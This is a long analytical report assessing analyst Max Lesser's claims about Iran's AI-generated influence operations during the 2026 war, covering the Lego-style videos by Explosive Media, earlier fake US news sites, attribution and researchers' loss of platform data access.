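# Max Lesser's account of Iran's AI influence operations in the 2026 war

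## The 2026 war, Iran's propaganda bodies and the basic terms

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Over the following weeks, pro-Iranian material made with generative AI spread widely on X, TikTok, Instagram and other platforms. It included music videos with Lego-style figures, fake images of damage to American ships and bases, and posts by invented people. In May, Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) that Iran was combining such material with hacking.

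How far that account holds depends largely on what role Iran's government played in the material and whether the material changed anyone's mind, both of which are hard to find out. The government made some of it, promoted some that other people had made, and had no visible role in the rest, but outsiders often can't tell which is which. It is also much easier to count a video's views than to measure its effect on viewers.

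### The war from February to December 2026

The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases the same day. Iranian media were reporting by 2 March that the country had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) of 19 June. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March and called for the closure to continue in his first public remarks.

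The heaviest fighting ended on 8 April with a two-week ceasefire, which President Trump later extended indefinitely. Talks in Islamabad on 11 April failed, and the next day Trump announced a US naval blockade. Lesser gave his interview during this period, when most of the shooting had stopped but there was no settlement.

A deal in June called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell its oil freely. Trump signed it on 17 June, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), though Xinhua dates the signing to 18 June. The US lifted its blockade on the 18th, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. lifts blockade of Iran and Iranian supreme leader endorses direct talks* (2026). Within ten days the two sides were firing at each other again over attacks on shipping. On 8 July the US struck 80 Iranian targets and Iran struck back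 at 85 US military sites, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) of 28 August, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. The June deal's 60-day period for reaching a final agreement ran out on 17 August. In late September negotiators in New York were again discussing a deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the US would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

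No such exchange had happened by early December. On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* of that day. The US military said its blockade had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels, and it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government. Iran says ships are hitting mines in the strait every day, the US says the strait is free of mines, and independent monitors have struggled to check Iran's claims.

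### The internet shutdown and the question of audience

For much of this period most Iranians could not see what their government was posting on foreign platforms. Behnam Ben Taleblu, who directs FDD's Iran programme, told a panel on 6 May that the country had been under a national internet blackout for 68 days (transcript in FDD's *AI on the Front Line*, 2026). That dates its start to 28 February, the day of the first strikes. The blackout had exceptions. On 10 March a government spokesperson said that connections would go to "those who can carry our voice further" (Tuquero 2026, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact).

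Taleblu reasoned that if people in Iran could not load the videos, they were presumably meant for foreigners. Lesser, on the same panel, agreed only in part. Explosive Media, the small Tehran-based group that made the best-known Lego-style videos, also publishes in Persian, and Lesser described its Persian videos as more violent, full of Shia religious imagery and plainly meant for viewers at home. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, went further, saying in March that Iran was making fake images "to lie to their own people". That is plausible for state television, which needs no internet connection, but it is a poor explanation for English-language posts on X during a blackout.

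Iran's earlier record does not settle the matter either. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation Witness told Tuquero that the most consistent target of Iran's information operations has been its own population during unrest. A 2021 study co-written by Alimardani examined more than 9.3 million tweets from Iranian operations between 2008 and 2020 and found that they mainly targeted the Arab world, not the United States. More than 86% of the Arabic tweets drew no interactions. Iran had targeted Americans before 2026, but on that evidence they were not its usual priority.

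Because of the shutdown, someone who posted regularly from inside Iran in March or April probably had a connection that the authorities had granted or at least tolerated, unless they had found a way around the block. This is a fairly weak reason to suspect some relationship with the state, since the authorities can let someone post without ordering them to.

### The Iranian bodies

Four organisations come up repeatedly.

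- The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is the military force charged with protecting the Islamic Republic, and it answers to the supreme leader. It runs covert social-media accounts and hacking units; in 2024 its hackers broke into Trump's election campaign and tried to pass the stolen files to journalists.
- The Basij is the IRGC's volunteer paramilitary force. Its contribution online is mostly manpower: members who post in support of the government and against its critics.
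- The Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) is the civilian intelligence service. The US government and security companies have tied several hacking groups to it, including some that pose as independent activists and publish what they steal. An attack in March killed its minister, Esmaeil Khatib.
- Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting (IRIB) is the state broadcaster. It has a legal monopoly on television and radio inside Iran and also runs channels for foreigners, such as the English-language Press TV.

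The foreign ministry belongs with these bodies because its embassies successfully posted comedy during the war, openly and from their own accounts. When Trump suggested in March that the US might control the Strait of Hormuz together with Iran, the embassy in South Africa posted a picture of a toy steering wheel in front of a car's passenger seat. The Soufan Center's *Iran's Use of Information Warfare* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, that embassy posts received hundreds of millions of views in the first 50 days of the war.

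### Influence operations, disinformation and deepfakes

An influence operation is an organised effort, open or hidden, to shape what a chosen audience believes, feels or does. Some writers use the term only for covert work, but this wider definition includes the embassy jokes. Disinformation, one tactic in influence operations, is false content spread by someone who knows it is false. A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI and presented as a record of something real. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term Meta popularised, means accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. Attribution means establishing who is behind an account, a video or an attack, and with what confidence.

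A case from the first day of the war shows that these terms don't always apply together. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the bombing of a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The bombing was real. Officials said it had killed more than 170 people, most of them children, and early investigations found that the US was probably responsible. But the backpack picture was AI-generated, as Tuquero recounts, which makes it a deepfake. It is disinformation only if whoever posted it knew it was fake, which is likely enough but hard to prove. The embassy posted it under its own name, so there was no inauthentic behaviour and attribution took no effort.

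No viewer takes a Lego-style video of Trump for real footage, so it is not a deepfake, and it may contain no factual claim for a fact-checker to test. Lesser stressed this on the May panel, arguing that a false picture is easier to rebut than a story. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab similarly told Tuquero that content from Iran's covert outlets is biased and secretly placed but "rarely wholly invented". Counting fakes would therefore miss much of Iran's propaganda.

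Attribution is the hardest of these to do well. Investigators rely on shared technical infrastructure, posting patterns, leaked documents and sometimes a confession, while the platforms hold registration data that outsiders never see. The US government has also cut back its work on attribution. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. The second Trump administration then closed its successor office and the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Much of the public evidence about 2026 comes from technology companies, universities and think tanks, which have access to different information and prefer different conclusions.

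### Five degrees of state connection

"Iranian propaganda" can mean anything from an IRGC office's output to a video by a teenager in another country who dislikes Trump. Alimardani said it is hard to know the motives of accounts that use AI to spread the government's narratives, and that they could be real sympathisers or contractors. The scale below separates these cases, and all its examples are invented.

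| Degree | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| State-run | A state body makes and publishes the material, openly or through accounts it controls | An IRGC office posts as a nurse in Texas |
| State-commissioned | A state body pays or instructs someone else to make it | A ministry orders ten clips about the US Navy from an animation studio |
| State-amplified | Someone else makes it and state channels spread it | A student in Lahore draws a cartoon, and an Iranian embassy reposts it |
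| Independently sympathetic | A supporter makes and spreads it without help from the state | A musician in Chicago records an anti-war song that praises Iran |
| Unknown or profit-seeking | Nobody has established who made it or why, or the motive is money | An account that used to sell phone cases posts fake missile footage for advertising income |

State amplification is the easiest of these to demonstrate, because reposts are public. Though a repost is good evidence that officials liked a video, it is very little evidence that they ordered it.

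This matters most for Explosive Media. The Soufan Center wrote on 24 April that the Iranian regime had promoted the group's videos but that its relationship with the group, if any, was unclear. That makes the videos state-amplified. Twelve days later Lesser, relaying other people's explanation for the videos' success, spoke of Iran "commissioning younger people" to make them, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence. Lesser also told Tuquero in March that accounts in India and Pakistan were spreading false claims about the war, some of them apparently for money. These accounts belong at the bottom of the scale.

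### Max Lesser and FDD

Lesser is a senior analyst on emerging threats at FDD's cyber and technology centre. Before that, Lesser led US policy analysis at Darktrace Federal, the arm of a cybersecurity company that sells to the US government, and supported the DISARM Foundation, which maintains a shared vocabulary for describing influence operations. According to FDD's biography, OpenAI has cited Lesser's research on foreign influence. Lesser's expertise is in tracing campaigns and accounts, and nothing in Lesser's career suggests a background in measuring public opinion.

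FDD was founded in 2001, and Taleblu described it on the May panel as "fiercely independent" and nonpartisan. It was among the most active opponents of the 2015 nuclear agreement and has argued for years for heavy sanctions and other pressure on the Islamic Republic. Iran's government sanctioned FDD and its chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, in 2019. An organisation with those views has a reason to present Iran as capable and dangerous. RFE/RL also has a stake, since it broadcasts to Iranians in Persian and competes with Iran's state media for their attention. Lesser told the panel that American broadcasters like RFE/RL should learn from the Lego videos and hand more of the work to young people.

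None of this makes Lesser wrong, and some of what Lesser said in May does not fit well with an interest in raising alarm. Lesser told the audience that the deepfake "apocalypse" news articles used to predict had not happened, and that none of the fake American news sites Iran set up before the 2024 election had gone viral. Claims that the new videos were working deserve more caution. Lesser said they were resonating with Americans, citing anecdote and the engagement visible on the platforms.

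## What Max Lesser said

Lesser set out his view of Iran's campaign twice in May 2026, a week apart. On the 6th he spoke on an FDD panel at a technology fair in Washington, and on the 13th his interview came out as RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes* (2026). The interview's editors shortened it, so the panel transcript is often the better guide to his reasoning. Eight of his claims matter most:

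1. The Lego-style videos are among the most successful propaganda Iran has ever aimed at foreigners.
2. The 2026 war is not the first "AI war".
3. Iran aimed the fakes it made during the 12-day war of June 2025 mostly at its own people.
4. What is new in 2026 is how well the material fits American culture.
5. Stories work better as propaganda than fakes do.
6. Several Iranian state bodies take part, alongside civilians who are partly or wholly independent.
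7. There is no proof that Iran coordinates its propaganda directly with Russia or China.
8. The United States is unprepared.

Lesser knows more about some of these than others. Much of what he said about state bodies, foreign partners and earlier campaigns is based on published investigations by him or his FDD colleagues. His views on what works with Americans come mostly from watching a great many videos as a self-described "professional doomscroller".

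### How successful the videos were

Lesser told RFE/RL that the Lego videos were probably Iran's best work for foreign audiences, or close to it, and on the panel he graded them A+. He had seen view counts in the millions and a lot of likes and shares. He couldn't give a total because the platforms kept removing accounts and the makers kept putting the videos back up. He also had anecdotes, including the songs getting stuck in his own head and a show of hands from attendees at an AI fair, who aren't typical of Americans in general.

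All of that supports the claim that the videos reached many people, but not the claim in FDD's transcript that they were resonating with Americans. Public view counts don't show where viewers live, and people share clips they find funny or outrageous as well as clips they agree with. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that pro-Iran memes were getting millions of views but that their influence was unclear, and Lesser offered nothing in May to settle this.

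Lesser is also comparing the videos with Iran's past efforts, which had mostly gone badly. The videos could easily be the most successful thing Iran has made for Americans even if they changed few minds.

### Earlier AI propaganda and the war of 2025

RFE/RL asked whether this was the world's first real AI war. Lesser said he wouldn't call it that, since Iran had already made deepfakes in June 2025 and spread them through state media. Before that, he had tracked AI-generated pictures of burning ships put out by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran backs, during their attacks in the Red Sea. Lesser is plainly right about the chronology, and there are other precedents. Tuquero recounts that in December 2023 an Iranian hacking group broke into streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Britain to show a broadcast with an AI-generated newsreader. In *The First AI War*, Factnameh,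 an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, had already used the label for the previous conflict.

Lesser's view that Iran aimed its 2025 fakes mainly at Iranians is harder to assess. He discussed one example with Tuquero, an AI-generated image of a downed F-35 fighter that Iranian state media shared. Lesser thought such pictures were meant to raise public confidence in Iran's defences. He was inferring the motive, though the inference is sensible for a picture on state media.

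However, Lesser himself found plenty of material aimed at foreigners in the same war. FDD (2025) published his findings on Iran Hayom, a network that posted in Hebrew and English on five platforms under a logo like that of the newspaper Israel Hayom. A related website shared a dedicated server with a video-making site, whose registered owner once worked for IRIB's Spanish-language channel. Lesser could not determine whether the man acted alone or with the government. On the panel, he described a second group, whose members pretended to be Israelis and posted messages such as "I'm losing all hope".

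In *Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare*, Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon quoted a similar judgement from Ari Ben-Am, co-founder of an Israeli data company and an FDD adjunct fellow in 2024. Ben-Am thought Iran had aimed its efforts at domestic and regional audiences as much as at Israel. Lesser's claim is therefore best supported for fake battlefield images in state media. Lesser himself said only that "a lot of" the deepfakes were for Iranians.

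### The fake American news sites of 2024

To make his main argument about cultural fit, Lesser drew a contrast with an earlier Iranian failure. He told the panel that before the 2024 US election, Iranian operators used AI to fill fake American news sites aimed at veterans, African Americans, Muslims in Michigan, the left and the far right. None of the sites went viral. He remembered articles with the AI prompt still in them, and a "Savannah Times" that posed as a local Georgia paper but ran an odd obituary for a president.

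The reports from 2024 largely support his account, though he had the site's name slightly wrong. It was called Savannah Time. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) placed it in a network called Storm-2035, part of a campaign running since at least 2020. Microsoft found signs that the operators were using AI tools to reword articles stolen from American publications and to write headlines that would attract search traffic. A week later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) announced that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts writing articles for five sites, including Savannah Time.

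FDD then used shared servers, patterns in email addresses and broken social-media links to connect 19 sites. FDD (2024) lists them, including Herald Alba, which supported Scottish independence. Lesser co-wrote the fuller account, FDD's *How U.S. Adversaries Undermine the Perception of Election Integrity* (2024), which covers eight sites that dealt heavily with the US election. The president in the obituary was presumably Iran's Ebrahim Raisi, who died in May 2024, since Savannah Time called his death a "tragedy". The only leftover prompt FDD documented was on a different site, Afro Majority.

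| Site | Intended readers | What gave it away or stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Afro Majority | African Americans | Left what looked like an AI prompt in an article; in July 2024 described Raisi, by then dead, as newly inaugurated |
| Not Our War | Veterans | Accused the US of secretly developing a weather weapon to use against Iran |
| La Línea Roja | Spanish speakers | Attacked Kamala Harris for supporting Israel |
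| Westland Sun | Muslims in Michigan | Took a line on Iran that favoured its government |
| Nio Thinker | Liberals | Called Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur" |
| Even Politics | Liberals | Kept publishing after a security company reported on it in 2022 |
| Savannah Time | Conservatives in Georgia | Mourned Raisi and called for diplomacy with Iran |
| Teorator | The far right | Claimed Democrats were rigging the election with foreign voters |

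Hardly anyone read the sites. *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction* (2024), from the think tank FDD, gives traffic estimates for them from Similarweb. Nio Thinker had the most traffic, with a little over 4,000 visits from the United States between June and August. Teorator had fewer than 400, and five of the eight sites had too little traffic for Similarweb to track. OpenAI rated the operation near the bottom of a six-point impact scale because it found no sign that real people were sharing the articles widely.

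Lesser gave several reasons why the Lego videos had done so much better. AI models had improved, which made the material more compelling, and the young people making it knew how people talk online. He added that the makers "actually say" they get tips from Americans on what to include, though this is their own boast. He told RFE/RL about a video in which an Iranian man talks to an anti-Trump liberal in Portland, with references to Black Lives Matter protests. Elsewhere he had noticed rainbow imagery, even though Iran persecutes gay people, and attacks on an "Epstein class" of American and Israeli elites.

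The websites were at least as carefully targeted as the videos, and probably more so, since a site for Muslims in one state has a narrower audience than a cartoon mocking Trump. Cultural fit in Lesser's sense therefore depends more on tone and format than on choosing the right group. The operators of the 2024 sites imitated American journalism badly, while the Lego videos borrow from American films and music and don't depend on viewers thinking an American made them.

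Lesser's explanation, cultural fit, is plausible but untested, because the 2024 websites and the 2026 videos differed in other ways too. The websites carried long articles that people had to go and find, whereas the videos were short and appeared in people's feeds. In 2024 there was also no war between the US and Iran to make Americans curious about Iran's side.

In 2024 Lesser had also hinted at another reason for the sites' failure, telling Marine Corps Times (2024) that FDD was exposing the network before it could go viral. That probably explains little, because the sites had plenty of time to find readers. Microsoft published its findings on 9 August, more than two-thirds of the way through the period for which FDD had traffic figures, and Nio Thinker had been publishing since October 2023. Exposure didn't deter the operators either. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), they were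 back on ChatGPT in 2025, writing short comments in English and Spanish for accounts that claimed to belong to locals.

### Why stories might beat fakes

Lesser's argument about stories starts from how people correct false claims. If a fake video shows the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in flames, someone can check whether the ship is burning and publish the answer. X users can then attach a correction to the post through Community Notes, where later viewers can see it.

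The story that Iran is a victim standing up to an imperial power is an interpretation of many events, some of them real, so no single check can refute it. If one supporting detail turns out to be false, people can still believe the story without it. Lesser's example was a Lego video that, as he recalled, showed Iran capturing an American pilot whom US forces had rescued. People challenged the video's makers about this, but he thought the correction made no difference.

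Citing Ajit Maan's book *Narrative Warfare*, Lesser argued that people hold on to such stories because the stories are part of their identity, and that facts play only a supporting role. From this he concluded that the most potent use of AI in propaganda is telling stories in the audience's own language, "even more so than deepfakes". As further support, he said the deepfake "apocalypse" never came, which he credited to public awareness, fact-checkers and Community Notes.

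Lesser is right that correcting a worldview is harder than correcting a picture. But a message that can't be refuted may still not change anyone's mind. Lesser had no comparison of how much stories and fakes shift opinion, and he admitted on stage that he was not a neuroscientist.

The failed prediction is also weaker evidence than it looks. In FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), Lesser's colleagues Leah Siskind and Marina Chernin described a "torrent" of AI-generated imagery, citing a New York Times count of more than 110 different pro-Iran deepfakes in two weeks. Their account and Lesser's can both be right, since fakes can be widespread without causing a catastrophe. But debunking can't repair some of the damage they do. Alimardani told Tuquero that people had dismissed a real photograph of the burial site for the Minab school's dead as a fake, and that exposing Iran's fake images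 of the bombing had helped those who deny it happened.

### State bodies and volunteers

When RFE/RL asked who was running the campaigns, Lesser named the Basij, units of the IRGC, the intelligence ministry and the state broadcaster. He added a "gray zone" of civilians who support the government and act independently or semi-independently.

His best published evidence concerns the Basij. In FDD's *Iranian Influence Operation Floods X With Anti-Protest Messaging* (January 2026), he and a research assistant documented at least 289 X accounts that posted identical Persian text within a minute of each other during that winter's protests. Most of the accounts shared material with Basij logos, and one user said outright that they were a member. Activity fell sharply when Iran cut off the internet on 8 January, which suggests that the operators were inside the country. The network's 30,000-odd posts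 got more than 18 million views in total, though most got little attention. FDD called the link to the Basij apparent, which seems about right. In May, Lesser gave RFE/RL an estimate of "probably thousands" of such accounts.

These accounts attacked protesters in Persian. They are good evidence of how the Basij works inside Iran, but they are little help in identifying who was making videos in English a few months later.

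The evidence for the grey zone comes from Telegram, the messaging app. In 2024 Lesser and his co-author found that some of the X accounts posting in Persian about the US election took their material from a Telegram channel with over 62,000 subscribers. The people who pretended to be Israelis in 2025 also had a channel, where organisers taught recruits to translate their messages with ChatGPT. It was open to anyone, and Lesser took such poor security as a hint that a non-state actor was in charge, though state operators can be careless too. He had also found a YouTube channel associated with the Basij that taught people to make content with AI, so some apparent volunteers may have had official training.

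Lesser placed Explosive Media in this zone too. He told RFE/RL that the group had admitted the government was a customer, but that nobody knew whether the government directed its work. His preferred term, "information warfare", doesn't suit such cases well, because the definition Bowman and Lesser (2024) used in testimony to Congress covers messages sent by nation-states, which would leave out a volunteer acting alone.

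Lesser is more careful in writing than in speech on this question. He told the panel that the man behind a website offering a bounty for Trump's killing was an employee of the state broadcaster, but FDD (2025) had written that the man "appears to have once worked" there.

### Russia and China

Lesser told RFE/RL that he had seen no concrete evidence of Iran, Russia and China planning propaganda together behind the scenes. But he had seen them use each other's content, repeat each other's narratives and copy each other's methods. For example, Russia stole and published material from Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, and Iran tried something similar with Trump's in 2024.

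One of his investigations shows why shared messages are poor proof of coordination. In FDD's *Pro-Iranian X Accounts Posing as Chinese, Russian, and North Korean* (2026), he and an intern examined eight accounts on X, nearly all of which began posting after the war started. Five seemed to be Chinese, two North Korean and one Russian, and they threatened the US and Israel on Iran's behalf. A made-up quotation from Kim Jong Un promised missile and even nuclear strikes. X's location labels put six of the eight accounts in West Asia or showed them connecting through its West Asian app. By 11 March the accounts had reposted each other 286 times and published identical posts 132 times.

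Lesser concluded that the accounts were probably coordinated and certainly useful to Iran, but he didn't claim that Iran ran them. They drew on Turkish and Arabic media as well as Iranian media, and whoever ran them could have done it for money. The accounts made Iran's partners look far more committed than they were.

Siskind and Chernin used stronger language three days later. They wrote that members of the "authoritarian axis" share technical know-how and amplify each other's propaganda, and that networks linked to the Iranian government had produced most of the fake war videos. But they added that this cooperation doesn't require close coordination or central command, which is fairly close to Lesser's position. Lesser's wording is safer because an outside researcher sees public posts and technical records, and would probably not see messages between governments even if they existed.

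### American readiness

Lesser's main evidence that the United States is unprepared was its lack of a meaningful response to the Lego videos. He conceded to RFE/RL that it is hard to say what the response should be. Free-speech protections rule out simply removing the videos, and anything removed from one platform turns up on another. On the panel, he also complained that nobody was coordinating the relevant work of the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

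Trump and Hegseth had both publicly denounced Iranian fakes in March, and the White House had released its own war video, which mixed military footage with clips from the game Call of Duty. Combs (2026) judged in *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos* that Explosive Media's work was getting significantly more shares and engagement.

David Millar, a former US intelligence officer, shared Lesser's worry. He had told Myers and colleagues in 2025 that most people would say the military was not ready for this kind of operation. But FDD itself had been much more optimistic at the end of 2024. Its analysts concluded in *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024) that foreign powers had not significantly affected that year's elections, apparently thanks to work by governments, companies and researchers.

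The two judgements are consistent if the defences have since weakened, and there is some evidence that they have. Besides the closures at the State Department and the FBI, Siskind and Chernin reported significant cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which belonged to the office overseeing US intelligence. A less flattering explanation for 2024 is that websites with a few hundred readers needed little resistance. In that case, 2024 did not really test the country's readiness, and the Lego videos are a serious test only if they change opinions.

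### What researchers can no longer see

A Defense Department employee in the panel's audience asked how much of the videos' popularity was real and how much came from fake accounts. Lesser said this was very difficult to answer because the platforms had made it much harder for people like him to investigate them.

One of his two examples was the cost of X's API, which lets software download posts in bulk. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, illustrates the cost with a well-known 2018 study of true and false news that used about 14.5 million posts. Academics could download these for free until February 2023, after which they needed a plan costing $42,500 a month. Under a pay-per-use option introduced in 2026, the same data would cost about $72,500. X gives the option's monthly limit as 3 million posts, so collecting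 the data would take nearly five months.

Lesser's other example was CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta closed in August 2024. Tech Policy Press reported that its replacement has tighter restrictions and no real-time tracking, a serious gap for anyone studying a war as it happens. TikTok limits how many posts a researcher can collect each day, according to Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. Lesser blamed the loss of access partly on a domestic political backlash against work on foreign influence. He gave no evidence for this, and X's wish to charge for data is at least as good an explanation for the loss of access there.

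Lesser said that with better access he would look for signs of fake amplification, such as new accounts with suspiciously high engagement, and then analyse those accounts in bulk. He wouldn't be surprised to find Iran using it for the Lego videos, but he hadn't been able to check. Some of the likes and shares that convinced him Americans were responding may therefore be fake, and he couldn't tell how many.

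## The Lego videos and hip-hop tracks

The makers of the best-known videos call themselves Explosive Media in English and Akhbar Enfejari, or "Explosive News", in Persian. They began making Lego-style videos in English on 7 March 2026, a week into the war. They often talk to journalists but never give their names, and most of what outsiders know about their methods comes from what they choose to disclose.

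### How the group works

According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), a representative calling himself "Mr Explosive" told the BBC in April that the team had fewer than ten people and had chosen Lego-style figures "because it is a world language". The group had described itself to The New Yorker as "a student-led media team with a background in social activism", according to NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them*. Its members belong to Generation Z, according to Lesser and the NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*.

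The group makes the animation and songs with AI and finishes them with ordinary digital editing. It says it can produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours if everyone works full time, but it doesn't release one every day. In Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026), the retired US Army intelligence officer Lawrence Cline put the total at about ten Lego-style videos by May. Working quickly helps the group joke about the news. By the morning after the April ceasefire, it had posted "IRAN WON!"

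The group has asked for donations in cryptocurrency. In an interview released on 30 November by CGTN, China's English-language state broadcaster, Mr Explosive said the group also sold and licensed its music. He added that a member of the US military sent it part of their monthly pay. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian-language report on the interview, treats this claim as unproven. A group of fewer than ten people using AI tools may not need much money, so the quality of the videos is weak evidence of state funding.

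Observers have explained the group's knowledge of American politics in different ways. Lesser credited the makers' youth and the tips they say they get from Americans. Alimardani told McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, that she saw the work of Iranian institutions that follow American opinion closely. 404 Media (2026) suggested a commercial explanation, that advertising rates reward content Americans watch, so people in many countries have studied what Americans like and sell courses on it. In an article carried by To Vima, Narges Bajoghli, an expert on Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, said the makers were using conversations "already happening on both the left and right".

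Bajoghli's explanation requires the fewest assumptions. Anyone who can get online can read what Americans say about Trump, without needing a government programme or a contact in Portland. But most Iranians couldn't get online that spring.

### "L.O.S.E.R." and the songs to ordinary Americans

"L.O.S.E.R.," a rap track whose refrain calls Trump a loser, was the group's big success of late March. The video shows heavy American casualties, the Epstein files and Trump wearing a crown. It also changes Trump's slogan to "Make Israel Great Again" and shows him lost in a maze patterned on the Iranian flag.

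Almost all of this comes from arguments Americans were already having. "Loser" is one of Trump's favourite insults, and the crown recalls the "No Kings" protests against him. Demands for the Epstein files came from his supporters as well as his opponents. A viewer can enjoy the song without thinking well of Iran. In a Pew poll cited by 404 Media, 61% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war, so the song also had a large natural audience. Many people who shared it probably already agreed with it.

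Kelsey Atherton, chief editor at the Center for International Policy, told 404 Media that "cartoonish antisemitism" ran through Iran's AI videos. Lesser's description of appeals to progressives largely leaves this out. In one Explosive Media video, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, walks Trump like a dog. Another has a chorus telling Americans that paedophiles run their government and "ordered you to die for Israel", Common Dreams (2026) reported. The idea that Israel secretly controls Washington has followers on the far right as well as the far left, so these videos could appeal to people beyond the anti-Trump liberal in Portland.

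At the end of April the group's tone changed. A song released on the 30th had less mockery and more history, including the CIA-backed coup of 1953 and the suffering caused by sanctions. Another followed on 2 May, with pictures of Iranians in food queues and under bombardment. Its lyrics, which Common Dreams (2026) printed at length, address Americans and distinguish them from their government: "It's not you, America. It's the ones who lead you." The singer sympathises with American workers and student protesters, calls them "victims of the same machine", and asks for talks instead of missiles. The Portland video that Lesser described a few days later as recent has much the same message and may belong to this series.

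The song is much gentler than "L.O.S.E.R.", but more one-sided than it sounds. One line blames "the leaders" for the war, which could include Iran's, but the specific accusations are all against American politicians. The song praises students who march in the United States, though Iran's authorities had violently suppressed mass protests at home only months earlier. When a Greek activist asked the group in July what it disliked about Iran's government, it replied that it doesn't discuss "internal criticisms with foreign audiences", according to The Press Project. The group may have declined out of loyalty, or because its members live in Tehran and want to avoid prison.

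The videos also contain plain falsehoods, and Lesser recalled one example, the capture of an American pilot. Taleblu, who moderated Lesser's panel, said in FDD's *AI on the Frontline* (2026) that he was struck by the accurate details in a video about downed American pilots, apparently the same one. He said a Lego figure wore the right Balochi dress for that part of Iran, and he had noticed similar care over the colours and warhead shapes of Iranian missiles. The makers evidently did their research, so the falsehood about the pilot is less likely to be an innocent mistake.

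### The Persian videos

Lesser based his view that the Persian videos were more violent and religious on looking through them on the day of the panel. He didn't say how many he had watched, so this is an informed impression rather than a systematic comparison. He also doubted that the group wanted Westerners to see the Persian videos.

The Persian Telegram channel also posts videos of human presenters alongside its Lego-style animation. The text accompanying one of these videos mocks Trump's demand that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours. That is ordinary political commentary, with less about Shia martyrs than Lesser's description would suggest.

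The English videos also included violence. In April, some showed Iranian missiles striking the White House. In July, days after the ceasefire collapsed, the group went further with a video about the US senator Lindsey Graham, who had died. In it, a cloaked figure frightens Graham into a fatal heart attack, and a medic then ticks "Lindsey" off a list on which the next name is "Laura". The right-wing activist Laura Loomer took this as a death threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*. The group asked "Who's next?" in its English caption and made Lego figures of other pro-Israel Americans, including the commentator Ben Shapiro.

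The group said the Graham video had reached 1.9 million views on X before X removed it and locked the account. Lesser's contrast between the two languages was probably fair in early May, but by July the group was threatening Americans in English on a platform with many American users.

### The Canadian study of the audience

The most detailed public study of Explosive Media comes from Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, a unit of the Canadian foreign ministry that monitors foreign information operations. In Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), the unit traced the group's first accounts to June 2025, when the group made Persian videos with human presenters and had few viewers. (NDTV also dates the Lego-style videos to June 2025, which seems to be a mistake.) The group's audience grew quickly after it switched to English Lego videos on 7 March.

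Russian and Iranian state media outlets, including Russia's RT, promoted the first Lego-style video on X within 12 hours of its release. The group then opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Bluesky and several other platforms, and put its songs on Spotify and SoundCloud.

The unit estimated that at least 83 million users worldwide saw the videos in March. It thought the true figure was higher, likely 200 million, because platforms kept removing the videos. It judged that they were probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation since the start of 2026, ahead of any Russian operation.

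These numbers are less reliable than they appear. The study uses "users" and "views" interchangeably. It describes the 83 million as users in one paragraph and as "total views" in another, and its charts show views. If the average viewer watched three videos, 83 million views would mean fewer than 28 million people. Beyond mentioning the removals, the study doesn't explain how the unit got from 83 million to 200 million. It also gives no viewing figures for the Russian operations it ranks lower.

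The chart of views by platform shows TikTok ahead of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. It omits X, so the total may not include views on the platform where state media first promoted the videos. Even so, 83 million views in a month is very high for a group of this size, and thousands of times the traffic of Iran's fake American news sites in 2024.

About 4 million of the views, or 4.38%, came from accounts with Russian or Iranian locations. The unit took this as a sign that the two countries' state media did very little to keep the videos popular. The figure is poor evidence for that claim, though the claim may well be true. If the figure refers to the people watching, it misses people elsewhere who found a video through RT. If it refers to the accounts posting, it misses Iranian embassies and anyone using software to disguise their location. Most Iranians were also offline, so the figure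 for Iran was almost certain to be low.

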